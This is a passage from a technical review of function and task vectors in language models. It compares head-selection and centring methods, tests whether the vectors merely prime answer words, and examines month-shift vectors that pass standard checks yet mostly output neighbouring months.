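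If the raw average matched the function vector after tuning, its weakness in 2023 would mostly be due to its settings. If the mean difference worked in the templates but not on bare queries, it would need the prompt to name the task. Adding another task's vector in each condition would show how much of any gain is specific to the task. If the function vector beat the centred average and the mean difference in every condition, that would be good evidence that selecting heads helps.

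All the methods should also get the same data for tuning. Kwon and colleagues do this for three of their baselines, including task vectors and function vectors, by using 32 labeled examples to choose the layer or heads.

### Subtracting each head's expected output

The centring idea also works for individual heads. Adler and colleagues compare what a head does on a task with what it would normally do. Their example prompts end in a colon, so they estimate the head's usual output at a colon in ordinary text:

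$$\hat a_{\ell j} = \sum_w P_{\ell j}(w)\,\mu_{\ell j}(w)$$

$P_{\ell j}(w)$ is the average attention that the head pays from a colon to token $w$, and $\mu_{\ell j}(w)$ is what the head typically copies from that token. The head's deviation on a task is the difference between its average output and this expected output:

$$r^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat a_{\ell j}$$

They select the ten heads with the longest deviations and sum those deviations. Once they have the expected outputs, this method takes one run of the model for each example prompt. Todd and colleagues' causal method takes a separate run for every head on every shuffled prompt, or 448 runs per prompt in GPT-J.

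Adler and colleagues compared the two complete methods in Gemma 2 2B, and also mixed them by using one method's heads with the other's way of building the vector. For each of six tasks, they split 60 word pairs three times into 20 for extraction and 40 for testing. They used one layer and one strength for all methods. The table gives zero-shot accuracy.

| Task | Causal heads, raw outputs (original method) | Causal heads, deviations | Deviation-ranked heads, raw outputs | Deviation-ranked heads, deviations (new method) |
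|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital city | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Language of a country | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Currency of a country | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |
| Average | 38% | 58% | 42% | 39% |

The original and new methods have almost the same average accuracy, at 38% and 39%, but they succeed on different tasks. The new method is far better at past tense and almost useless for capitals. The paper's abstract describes the methods' accuracy as "comparable", which is true on average but a poor description of most individual tasks.

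Combining causal heads with deviations gives the best average result. Subtracting the expected output improved these heads' vectors on five of the six tasks and made no difference on the sixth, so the original function vector also seems to carry general content that makes it less effective. Centring the layer average but not the function vector gives the layer average an advantage.

Subtraction slightly lowered the deviation-ranked heads' average accuracy when the researchers summed the heads' outputs into one vector. Adding each head's output at its own layer instead raised accuracy by about 13 points on average across all the combinations. French translation with the new method rose from 26% to 71%, so its low score in the table is partly due to how the researchers added the vector.

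To test whether subtraction also helps with choosing heads, Adler and colleagues ranked heads by the length of their raw average output. Five or six of the top ten stayed the same, but accuracy on capital cities fell to zero at every strength. They conclude that subtraction is what finds the task heads, but the evidence is weak because heads ranked by deviation also did badly on capitals, reaching 1% with a summed vector and about 20% with separate vectors.

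They also suggest that the causal ranking is noisier on tasks where the model can guess the answer from a shuffled prompt. The results don't fit this very well. In shuffled prompts, the right answer had an average probability of 0.28 for currencies, where the causal heads did better, and only 0.04 for French translation, where they did worse.

In GPT-J, the two methods gave nearly identical accuracy on the three tasks tested. The new ranking selected seven of the ten original heads for antonyms, five for capitals and four for past tense. Accuracy was 84–86% on antonyms, 76–77% on capitals and 97–100% on past tense, whichever heads and outputs the researchers used.

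The past-tense result also shows how much the settings can matter. The original ten heads reached 100% in this test, while Todd and colleagues got 20% from them in the same model. Adler and colleagues added each head's output at its own layer and doubled the strength. They also used a different template and different word pairs, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Todd and colleagues had already found that adding the outputs at their own layers helped with past tense, even at normal strength.

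### Different vectors with the same name

These studies use the name "function vector" for sums of raw head outputs, sums of deviations, and differences between whole hidden states. Shih and colleagues use it for a fourth kind of vector, which they compute by summing five heads' average outputs for each of two values of a state and subtracting one sum from the other.

Nadaf's vectors provide evidence that examples shift the hidden state in a useful direction on many tasks. They can't show that the same few heads are used for those tasks, because the whole hidden state includes the output of every earlier layer.

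In the Gemma results, the number of tasks on which a vector works depends on how the vector is built, even with the same model, queries and scoring. If at least 10% accuracy counts as working, the original method works on four of the six tasks: antonyms, capitals, past tense and languages. The new method also works on four, but with French in place of capitals. Causal heads with deviations work on all six, though French only just passes.

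## Testing whether the vector only promotes likely answer words

When a function vector makes GPT-J answer "Peru" with "Lima", the vector may represent the task of naming a capital, or it may only make every capital more likely by the same amount. An equal increase could still produce "Lima", because GPT-J presumably already associates Peru with Lima more than with Paris. If the vector worked this way, it would contain only an output vocabulary, the set of words that can be answers to the task.

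We can call this explanation priming. If $z(w \mid x)$ is the model's score for word $w$ after query $x$, then priming means that the vector changes the score to

$$z'(w \mid x) = z(w \mid x) + b(w)$$

where the boost $b(w)$ depends on the word but not on the query. Here is an example with invented scores for the query "Peru":

| Next word | Score without vector | Boost | Score with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
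| Peru | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Lima | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Paris | 2 | 5 | 7 |

"Lima" wins, although the vector did just as much for "Paris".

A vector could produce such a boost directly, by pointing towards the answer words in a form the model's output layer can decode. It could also do so indirectly, by carrying a signal such as "a city comes next" that later layers turn into a boost for every city. Most published tests address direct promotion, and indirect promotion is harder to rule out.

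### Reading a vector through the output layer

To predict the next token, the output layer rescales the model's final state to a standard size, scores each token by comparing the state with a stored vector for that token, and converts the scores into probabilities. Todd and colleagues call this procedure $D$ and apply it to the function vector $v_t$, a technique called the logit lens. The result, $D(v_t)$, shows which words the model would predict if its final state were the function vector.

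The table shows the top decoded words for nine tasks, along with how well each vector works in GPT-J's zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Top decoded words | Accuracy with vector |
|---|---|---|
| Capital city | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid | 83% |
| Capitalize | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container | 71% |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy | 48% |
| Plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones | 47% |
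| English to French | Fragments such as "masc" and "embr" | 45% |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed, answered | 20% |
| Sentiment | positive, negative, neutral | Little effect |
| Sport of an athlete | basketball, football, soccer, baseball, tennis | Little effect |
| Synonym | edible, adjective, noun, slang, caster | Little effect |

Most of the vectors decode to possible answers, which made priming a serious possibility, but the decodings predict poorly which vectors work. The sentiment and sport vectors decode to near-perfect lists of answers, yet they are among the four vectors that had little effect in GPT-J. The French vector decodes to nonsense and still gets 45%. If function vectors worked by directly promoting the words they decode to, we would expect the sentiment and sport vectors to work and the French vector to fail.

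### Rebuilding a vector from its words

Todd and colleagues tested the idea by building new vectors that decode to the same words as the originals. They took the decoded distribution $D(v_t)$, kept only the top $k$ words, and searched for a vector that decodes to this shortened distribution $Q_{tk}$:

$$\hat v_{tk} = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{tk}, D(v)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. They did this for the top 100 words and for all roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. The matches were almost exact, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.015 in every case. They then added the rebuilt vectors to zero-shot prompts in place of the originals.

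| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital city | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Average | 52.2% | 16.9% | 32.7% |

GPT-J averages about 5.5% on these tasks without a vector. Relative to that baseline, the top 100 words reproduce about 24% of the function vector's gain, and the full vocabulary about 58%. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector contains necessary information beyond its top decoded words, although part of its effect may come from promoting those words.

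The full-vocabulary result is much harder to interpret than it looks. Let $n$ be the vector after the output layer has rescaled it, and let $r_w$ be the stored vector for word $w$. For any two words $w$ and $u$,

$$\log \frac{p_w}{p_u} = (r_w - r_u) \cdot n$$

Ignoring any constants that the output layer adds to each score, each pair of words gives one equation for the unknown numbers in $n$. With 50,000 words there are 49,999 independent comparisons, but $n$ has only 4,096 numbers. Unless the stored vectors are very unusual, a perfect match leaves only one possible $n$. The rebuilt vector would then be the original function vector, except that rescaling removes its length and its average value, so its success wouldn't show that a list of words is enough.

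Its partial failure is ambiguous too. The search gives little weight to improbable words, so a rebuilt vector can differ from the original in directions that barely affect the decoded probabilities. If those directions matter for the task, then Todd and colleagues are right that the vector contains something its decoded words don't reveal. But the rebuilt vector might do worse only because its length is wrong, since $D$ gives no information about length and a vector's length affects its accuracy. Researchers could check this by scaling each rebuilt vector to the length of the original and reporting the cosine similarity between them.

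The top-100 test doesn't have this problem, because 100 words leave thousands of dimensions free. Its weakness is that 100 words can cover only a small share of the answers in a large dataset. The antonym dataset has 2,398 pairs, so if all the answers were different, 100 words could cover only about 4% of them. A vector built from so few words would probably fail on most queries even if priming were the right explanation. The capitals dataset has only 197 pairs, so 100 words could cover about half the answers. This may be why capitals are the main exception, with 58% accuracy from the top 100 words, or 70% of the function vector's accuracy.

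Oddly, adding the rest of the vocabulary lowered accuracy on capitals to 29%. Perhaps the shortened list, which gives all the probability to 100 words, produces a vector that promotes city names more strongly. The results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 points. Still, the capitals result is the best evidence in this experiment that a list of words can reproduce much of a function vector's effect, at least when there are few possible answers.

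### Tasks that run in a circle

Todd and colleagues also argue from tasks that lead back to where they started. Suppose the antonym vector were a constant offset $v$ between word embeddings (the vectors that represent individual words). Adding it to "big" would have to give "small", and adding it to "small" would have to give "big":

$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

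So $v$ would be zero and the two words would be identical. The same argument works for longer cycles. Seven steps of "next day" lead from Monday back to Monday, so $7v$ would be zero. Yet a single function vector does trigger these tasks.

This rules out a constant offset, but priming could work without one. A vector that promotes adjectives could help the model go from "big" to "small" and from "small" to "big", because the model already associates each word with the other. The antonym vector might help even without promoting adjectives. GPT-J often repeats the query when it has no examples, so a vector that mainly stopped this repetition could help if the opposite was the next most likely word.

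Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as an exception among two-way tasks, which is another reason not to rely on antonyms. When the task was to switch a letter's case, their task vector usually produced the right letter in an unpredictable case. We would expect the same result from priming if the vector promoted letters of both cases and the query then determined which letter appeared.

The tasks of giving the next and the previous item in a sequence are more useful, because their answers are largely the same words. These are some of GPT-J's answers:

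| Query | No vector | Next-item vector | Previous-item vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| December | December | January | November |
| z | z | a | y |
| seven | eight | eight | six |

We can extend the cyclic argument to show that priming can't explain success on both tasks. Number the days from 1 to 7, with day 1 following day 7. For a next-item vector to work by priming, the following day must beat the preceding day for every query $x$:

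$$z(x+1 \mid x) + b(x+1) > z(x-1 \mid x) + b(x-1)$$

If we add up these inequalities for the whole week, each day's boost appears once on each side and cancels. What remains is

$$\sum_x z(x+1 \mid x) > \sum_x z(x-1 \mid x)$$

This means that the model must already favor the following day, on average, before anyone adds a vector. A previous-item vector that worked by priming would require the model to favor the preceding day instead. The model can't favor each over the other, so if both vectors work for the whole week, at least one of them does more than boost a fixed set of words.

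The published answers cover only two of the seven days, so they don't complete the proof. Todd and colleagues report that both vectors raise accuracy well above the zero-shot level in GPT-J and in all three sizes of Llama 2, but they measured accuracy on a mixture of days, months, letters and numbers. Testing all seven days with both vectors would take 14 queries.

### Words that rise for one query and not another

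Another way to test priming is to look at which words the vector promotes after different queries. Todd and colleagues measured how much each token's log probability changed when they added the capital-city vector. The table shows the five tokens whose log probability rose most after each of two queries, and four of the capitals that the vector decodes to.

| Token | After "South Africa" | After "Syria" |
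|---|---|---|
| Largest rise | Pret, +4.7 | Damascus, +4.9 |
| Second largest | Johannes, +4.2 | Tart, +4.2 |
| Third largest | Dur, +4.0 | Raqqa, +4.1 |
| Fourth largest | Cape, +3.9 | Dam, +4.0 |
| Fifth largest | Kimber, +3.7 | Aleppo, +3.8 |
| London | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Moscow | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Paris | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Bangkok | +0.3 | +1.3 |

After "South Africa", the vector raised "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 3.4 more than it raised "London". If these values are natural logarithms, "Pret" became about 30 times as likely relative to "London" as before.

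Priming can't explain these results, even if the vector boosts "Pret" more than "London". Priming would give each word a fixed boost, so the difference between the two boosts would be the same after every query. After "Syria", "London" rose by 2.2, so "Pret" would have risen by 5.6. That would put "Pret" above "Damascus" at the top of the list, but it isn't among the top five.

The results also show some sign of priming. London, Moscow, Paris and Bangkok all became more likely after both queries, and the differences between their increases were nearly the same for each query. "London" rose by 1.0 more than "Bangkok" after "South Africa" and by 0.9 more after "Syria". The vector seems to make capitals in general slightly more likely and cities in the right country much more likely.

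But Johannesburg and Durban aren't capitals, and "Johannes" rose almost as much as "Pret". These numbers are consistent with a vector that means "name a city in this country", with Pretoria coming out on top because GPT-J already preferred it. The vector contains more than a list of words, but it may not capture the full task of naming the capital.

The antonym vector shows a similar pattern. After "static", the tokens that rose most included "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic", with gains of 3.7 to 4.0. The words that the vector decodes to barely changed, with "counterpart" rising by 0.4 and "lesser" falling by 0.3. So the decoded words can be very different from the words that the vector promotes most after processing by the later layers. However, Todd and colleagues give only two queries for each of three tasks, so the same comparison on a whole dataset would be useful.

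They also point out that function vectors have almost no effect in late layers. A vector that directly promoted the answer words should still work there, because fewer layers remain to alter it. This is good evidence against direct promotion, but the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length may have less influence near the end. The weak late-layer effect isn't evidence against indirect priming, since a signal such as "a city comes next" would need later layers to act on it.

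### Vectors that decode to nonsense or to the name of the task

Nadaf decoded mean-difference vectors from six newer models and found few answer words. On average, fewer than two of a vector's top 50 words (0.3–3.5%) were correct answers to any query in the task. Even for tasks with more than 90% accuracy, such as past tense and plurals, the top words included fragments like "deo", "aber" and "oman". The main exception was the task of giving a word's first letter. In base Llama 3.1 8B, about 82% of the top words for that task's vector were single characters, though not the right letters.

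Nadaf also tried a tuned lens, which adjusts the activations of each layer to look more like those of the last layer before decoding them. This raised the average share of correct answers only from 1.8% to 2.3%. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than directions toward answers.

Nadaf describes this as replicating Todd and colleagues on more tasks and models, but most of Todd and colleagues' vectors did decode to plausible answers. The choice of model may explain the difference. Dong and colleagues note that answer words are particularly prominent in GPT-J, which Nadaf didn't test. Nadaf's vectors also work best in early layers, where the output layer is known to decode activations poorly.

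The incoherent decodings are strong evidence against direct promotion in these models, but they provide little evidence about indirect priming, because a vector could make later layers favor all Spanish words without itself resembling any Spanish word.

Nadaf's broader claim, that vectors can steer a model towards answers that can't be decoded from any layer, also has a problem. With a vector, base Llama names the right capital within five tokens up to 88% of the time. Yet Nadaf reports that even with the vector added, the right answer is among the logit lens's top ten tokens for at most 7.8% of queries at any layer. If this includes the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, the two figures must measure different things. Llama might write a few other tokens before the capital, or it might write the name with a different token from the one counted as correct. In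 either case, some of the "undecodable" answers could be a result of the scoring.

Decoding can also reveal words that describe a task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose outputs decode to such words. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, one head decodes to "opposite" when the prompt asks for an antonym. Another decodes to "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital and to "companies" when the prompt asks for a product's maker. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. They differ from the heads that make up function vectors.

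To test whether these heads matter, the researchers averaged their outputs on informative prompts, scaled up the averages, and inserted them into zero-shot prompts. This recovered between 10% and 90% of task performance, depending on the task. As a control, they inserted outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency when the target task was naming its capital. These had much less effect.

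A vector that means "opposite" specifies a relation between the query and the answer, which priming can't do. But a vector that means "cities" only describes the type of answer, so it could work through indirect priming. The currency control doesn't rule this out, because currencies and capitals have different output vocabularies, so one vector would fail to replace the other even if both worked by priming.

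### Why answer words appear at all

Dong and colleagues explain the answer words with their simplified model, in which a task vector blends the inputs and answers of the examples. The model's output layer uses only the blended answers, so decoding the vector gives a mixture of the examples' answers.

If this is right, answer words could be a by-product of how the vector forms, so finding them wouldn't show that the vector works by promoting them. But the same model also shows how priming could arise, because its vector promotes the same blend of demonstrated answers after every query, and the query can change only the strength and sign of the output. Real vectors clearly do more, but the blend may account for part of their effect.

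The blend also has a plausible source in real models. Induction heads are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy whatever followed them. At the last arrow of a prompt with examples, they copy the answers that followed earlier arrows. Todd and colleagues found that three of the ten heads in GPT-J's function vectors behave like this on repeated random tokens. All ten attend mostly to the answers in the examples.

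In their 2025 work on recognition and learning heads, Yang and colleagues found that induction heads mainly help a model recognize the possible labels. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning, about what we would expect by chance. Those experiments used newer models and classification tasks, so the findings may not apply to GPT-J's heads.

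Researchers could test this idea by extracting one capital-city vector from examples about African countries and another from examples about European countries, then trying both vectors on both continents. If the answers in the examples matter, each vector should decode to capitals from its own continent and work better there. If the vector represents the general task, the choice of examples should make little difference.

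### When a list of colors is enough

One of Nadaf's controls shows how easily a list of likely answers can look like knowledge of a task. Nadaf trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the right answer from a model's activations in zero-shot prompts, and tested them on inputs outside the training data. When the task was to name an object's color, the right answer was among a probe's top ten guesses for 82–88% of objects, depending on the model.

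Nadaf then trained identical probes after randomly reassigning the colors to the objects. These probes couldn't have learned any real connection between objects and colors, but they scored 88–99%. With so few common colors, a probe can score well by always listing the ten most frequent ones. Nadaf therefore rejected the apparent success on this task in all six models. Some positive results survived the same check. On the task of naming an item's category, the real probe in base Gemma 2 9B beat the one trained on shuffled answers by 74 points.

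Although this control is about probes and so doesn't show that function vectors work by priming, it casts doubt on one of Nadaf's other results. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding the color vector raised the share of objects whose correct color was among a layer's top ten tokens from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the vector writes information about the answer into later layers, but a vector that promoted ten common colors after every query could produce the same jump. Priming is a less likely explanation for the antonym vector's similarly large effect in that model, because the 95 antonym pairs have many more possible answers.

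The same concern applies to ordinary accuracy. In base Llama, the color vectors raised accuracy from 3% to 36%. If 30 of Nadaf's 85 objects were green, a vector that made the model always answer "green" would give it 35% accuracy. Evaluators should report how often the most common answer is correct, especially for tasks with few answers.

### A direct test of priming

A more direct test is to give the model the possible answers without the mapping and see how well it does. In a sentiment task, the prompt might be "Possible answers: positive, negative", followed by the review. For capitals, it would list the 197 capitals in random order, without the countries. A shuffled-label prompt also shows the model possible answers, but it includes example inputs and misleading pairs as well.

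Researchers could also calculate how far priming can go without changing the prompt. Suppose every word on the list gets the same boost. As the boost grows, more and more of the model's answers come from the list, but the order of the words on the list never changes. The highest accuracy that an equal boost can reach is therefore the accuracy the model gets without a vector when it has to choose from the list. (Unequal boosts could do slightly better, for example by correcting a bias towards "positive".)

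The next table compares a task with two possible answers to one with 197. The accuracies are invented, except those for random guessing.

| | Sentiment | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess from the list | 50% | 0.5% |
| No vector, any word allowed | 0% | 5% |
| No vector, choice limited to the list | 80% | 66% |
| Function vector, any word allowed | 82% | 83% |
| Real examples | 95% | 100% |
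| Headroom recovered, compared with no vector | 86% | 82% |
| Headroom recovered, compared with the list | 13% | 50% |

The two vectors score equally well on the usual measure. After we account for priming, the sentiment vector adds almost nothing, while the capitals vector still achieves half of the remaining possible improvement.

A large number of possible answers doesn't by itself rule out priming, because the model can use the query to choose among them. The number of promoted words that fit the query matters more. Peru has only one capital, so promoting all capitals could work very well. Priming should be less effective for antonyms, because a list of adjectives contains "warm" and "cool" as well as "cold", and all three are related to "hot".

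The fairest comparison would be with a vector built from prompts that only list answers. Researchers could record the same heads on these prompts, sum their average outputs, scale the result to the function vector's length, and add it at the same layer. Unlike a direct change to the scores, this vector could also contain an indirect signal such as "a city comes next". If it worked as well as the function vector, there would be little reason to think the function vector contains a mapping.

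None of the studies discussed here ran this full comparison, but two come close for classification. Kwon and colleagues score only the possible labels, so their result without a vector already includes any gain from boosting all the labels equally. The function vector's lead of about three points over that result in Llama 3.1 8B is therefore its full advantage over priming in that test.

The other is the study of recognition heads by Yang and colleagues. They choose these heads by how much of each head's output lies in the space spanned by the output layer's vectors for the labels:

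$$\text{recognition score} = \lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\text{labels}}\, a_{\ell j} \rVert$$

The score doesn't depend on which label is correct, so it selects heads for promoting the output vocabulary. Vectors built from these heads still raised zero-shot classification accuracy close to the level reached with real examples. They aren't pure priming vectors, because each head's output could also contain other information about the task. Removing everything outside the label space would make the test stricter. For tasks with many possible answers, the closest existing test is by Todd and colleagues, who rebuilt the vector from 100 words. The rebuilt vector reached 58% on capitals and 5% on antonyms.

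## Checking which function the vector performs

A vector can contain more than a list of answer words and still perform the wrong task. Suppose a researcher extracts a vector from examples that move each month forward by three, adds it to prompts with no examples, and sees accuracy rise. The vector may move months forward by three, or it may perform a simpler function that gives the right answer often enough to raise accuracy. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show what the wrong answers have in common.

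### Twelve shifts and six sets of months

An August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, describes a failure of this kind. Each task is to move a month forward by $k$ places, with $k$ from 0 to 11. For a shift of three, "March" should give "June" and "November" should give "February". The researchers used the method of Todd and colleagues to extract a function vector for each shift from Llama 3.2 3B.

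They did this with six sets of months: all 12, nine of the 12, January–June, July–December, January–April and September–December. Every prompt had the same number of examples, so prompts from the smaller sets repeated months more often.

The vectors passed three standard checks. First, the model could do the tasks from examples. Even on the weakest shift in each set, it got 38–83% right, compared with 8% without examples. Second, vectors from two separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Third, adding even the vectors from the worst set raised accuracy in zero-shot prompts from 8% to 26% and made the right answer 3.3 times as likely.

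For shifts of two to ten, vectors from the four smallest sets tended to make the model answer with the month just before or after the query. With the September–December vectors, it did this about 95% of the time, giving the month before and the month after almost equally often. Given "March" and a vector for a shift of six, for example, the model would typically answer "February" or "April" instead of "September".

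The first check couldn't have revealed this, because it tests the model without any vector. The second check shows only that the extraction gives nearly the same vector each time. Vectors from the restricted sets were slightly more stable than those from all 12 months (0.991–0.993 compared with 0.980). High similarity is also easy to get here, because all the shifts share a single component that made up 80–95% of the vectors. If that is a share of squared length, even vectors for two different shifts would have a similarity of roughly 0.80–0.95.

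### How mostly wrong vectors can triple accuracy

The third check fails because it averages accuracy over all twelve shifts. Without a vector, the model repeats the query, which is right only for a shift of zero, so its accuracy is 1/12, or 0.083. If the vectors worked perfectly for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 and never for the other nine, accuracy would be 3/12, or 0.25.

The published figures for the September–December set fit this pattern closely. On the other nine shifts, about 95% of answers were neighbors and about 1% were right. If the three easy shifts were always right, average accuracy would be

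$$\frac{3 \times 1.00 + 9 \times 0.01}{12} \approx 0.26$$

These vectors handle three shifts and fail on the rest, but a weak, general set that got 26% right on every shift would have the same average accuracy. Reporting accuracy for each shift would distinguish the two cases.

The same arithmetic shows that the post goes slightly too far in describing the broken vectors as completely ignoring $k$. For any query $x$, the 12 shifts have 12 different right answers. If the model gave answer $y$ with the same probability $P(y \mid x)$ whichever shift's vector it received, average accuracy would be

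$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=0}^{11} P(x+k \mid x) \le \frac{1}{12}$$

That is no better than the 0.083 without a vector. An accuracy of 0.26 means that the vectors do have different effects on the model, probably enough to distinguish staying put, moving forward by one and moving back by one, but they seem not to distinguish the larger shifts.

### Scoring the intended answer against a rival

To measure the failure, the researchers used a margin:

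$$\text{margin} = \text{share of intended answers} - \text{share of rival answers}$$

The rival answer here is either neighboring month. A margin is meaningful only when the intended and rival answers differ, so the researchers left out shifts of 1 and 11. They also left out a shift of zero, for which the right answer is next to both neighbors. A vector scores +1 if it always performs the intended shift and −1 if it always gives a neighboring month.

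| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, weakest shift | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The first check is misleading here. A researcher who picked the set with the best accuracy from examples would choose January–June over the full set, even though the January–June vectors give neighbors more often than right answers.

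Even the full set's vectors produced many wrong answers. A margin of +0.35 means that between 35% and 67.5% of answers were right, depending on how many were neither right nor neighbors.

The September–December vectors failed even when the researchers tested them only on those four months. The margin was −1.000, meaning every answer was a neighbor, so unfamiliar months don't explain the failure. The researchers also tried 672 combinations of settings, including different layers and strengths, and none gave a positive margin. The best margin was 0.00. A model that just repeats the query also scores 0.00, so the vector may have had no effect in that case.

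This search doesn't prove that the larger shifts are missing from the vectors. Increasing the strength also amplifies the component common to all shifts, which may mask the part specific to each shift. Subtracting the average of the 12 vectors before scaling them up would be a better test.

The margin has two weaknesses. Random guessing would score about −0.08 (1/12 − 2/12) rather than zero, because there are two neighbors and only one right answer. A researcher also has to choose the right rival. If a vector made the model skip ahead two months whatever the shift, the margin against neighbors would be close to zero and wouldn't reveal the pattern. It would be safer to publish a table with a row for each shift's vector and a column for each distance between query and answer. Working vectors would put their answers on the diagonal, and a rival common to all the vectors would put them in a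 single column.

The researchers also compared two ways of setting a threshold for chance. One used the highest score from 300 sets of random data. The other used the real vectors with their shift labels shuffled. Relative to the shuffled threshold, the random one was about 150 times too low on two tests and 100 times too high on another. The median ratio of 0.79 would have hidden these disagreements. The thresholds probably differ because random data, like the random vectors discussed earlier, lack the structure that real function vectors share. Shuffling the labels keeps this structure and breaks only the link between a vector and its shift.

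### How the examples shape the vector

The post suggests that three distinct input months may be too few to determine the task, so the vector falls back on a familiar one, such as giving the next or previous item. This explanation is doubtful because a single pair such as "March → June" already rules out both of those tasks. With the same kinds of prompt, the model also inferred the shift well enough to apply it to months missing from the examples, so it evidently had information that the extracted vector did not convey.

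A better starting point is the finding of Wang and colleagues that the function vector from one prompt is close to a weighted sum over its examples:

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector the model forms when the final token can attend only to example $i$ and the query. Changing the examples changes the terms of the sum, and the model can also weight those terms unequally.

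To study how models weight examples, the researchers built prompts in which some examples fit more than one task. "Let → let" could mean past tense or copying, while an informative pair such as "make → made" rules out copying. In prompts with ten examples, three of them informative, those three received 61% of the attention that the heads behind the function vector directed at examples. When the researchers blocked information from passing between examples, the share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that equal attention would give. Models therefore use the context to determine which examples to rely on, but this can't help when every example in the prompt is ambiguous.

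For the months, suppose that each example's vector has a part $s$ common to all shifts, a part $c_k$ for the shift, and a part $m_i$ for the particular month:

$$v_i = s + c_k + m_i$$

The $m_i$ should mostly cancel when averaged over months from the whole year, but they may not when averaged over September to December, leaving a vector that partly represents autumn. This would explain why less varied examples give a less clean vector, but not why the result is a neighboring month, especially for queries from another part of the year.

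The number of distinct months may not be the cause either. All four sets that failed consist of consecutive months, while the nine-month set that worked does not. The two four-month sets are equally diverse, yet their margins are −0.70 and −0.94. Extracting vectors from January, April, July and October would help test this. If those vectors worked, the closeness of the months would be the problem, and counting distinct inputs would not detect it.

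The study is also limited to one model and one family of tasks, and only one extraction method worked. Vectors made with the method of Hendel and colleagues had negative margins even for all 12 months, so we can't tell from them whether diversity matters for that method. The results come from a single forum post, though the researchers have released their code.

### Vectors that carry a specific number

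Other experiments show that function vectors can carry a precise shift. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied adding a constant $k$ between 1 and 30. A prompt might contain "12 → 17" and "40 → 45", and then "63 →". The answer, 68, can't be inferred from the query alone. By the same reasoning as for months, vectors whose effect didn't depend on $k$ would have an average accuracy of at most 1/30, or about 3%.

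In Llama 3 8B Instruct, function vectors built from 33 heads reached 85% accuracy in zero-shot prompts, compared with 87% for prompts with five real examples. The researchers found these heads by optimizing a weight for every head on 25 values of $k$, the number to add. The weighted vectors scored 87% on the five held-out values. This is strong evidence that the vectors specify which number to add.

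Hu and colleagues also traced where the number came from. When the examples in a prompt disagreed about $k$, the main heads still extracted the difference between each example's output and input. This fits well with the idea that a function vector is a sum of contributions from separate examples.

These results suggest another explanation for the failed month vectors. In Llama 3.2 3B, the model used in the month study, heads ranked by the original method gave only 10% accuracy on addition, while the optimized heads gave 75%. The original ranking may miss heads that carry the size of a shift. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same method partly worked with all 12 months. Repeating the month study with optimized heads would show whether a narrow set of examples still produces neighboring months.

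### Putting two tasks in conflict

Another way to identify a vector's function is to insert it when the prompt demonstrates a different task. Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of task A and then inserted the task vector for task B. Both tasks accept the same inputs, so the answer shows which task the model performs.

| Task A, in the examples | Task B, in the vector | Accuracy on A, no vector | Accuracy on B, with vector | Lowest possible margin for B over A |
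|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 | +0.54 |
| Last in a list | First in a list | 0.95 | 0.78 | +0.56 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 | +0.90 |

The last column assumes that every wrong answer for task B was right for task A. Even then, the margins are well above the +0.35 of the best month vectors. A vector that only made the model follow its examples more closely would have favored task A.

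The three pairs don't all provide the same evidence. Uppercase letters and "-ing" forms come from different vocabularies than the competing tasks' answers, so the vector could succeed partly by promoting likely answer words. The list tasks avoid this problem because both answers come from the same list. But LLaMA 13B gives the first letter 77% of the time without any help, so a vector that only erased the model's information about task A might do about as well as the 78% in the table. Reversing the pair would be much more informative, because the model rarely gives the last letter by default.

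Hendel and colleagues also extracted 50 vectors for each task from different examples and found that the vectors formed a separate cluster for each task. This shows that the vectors differ between tasks and are stable across examples, but it doesn't identify their functions. The examples also always came from the full dataset, so the test couldn't show what happens when examples are less varied.

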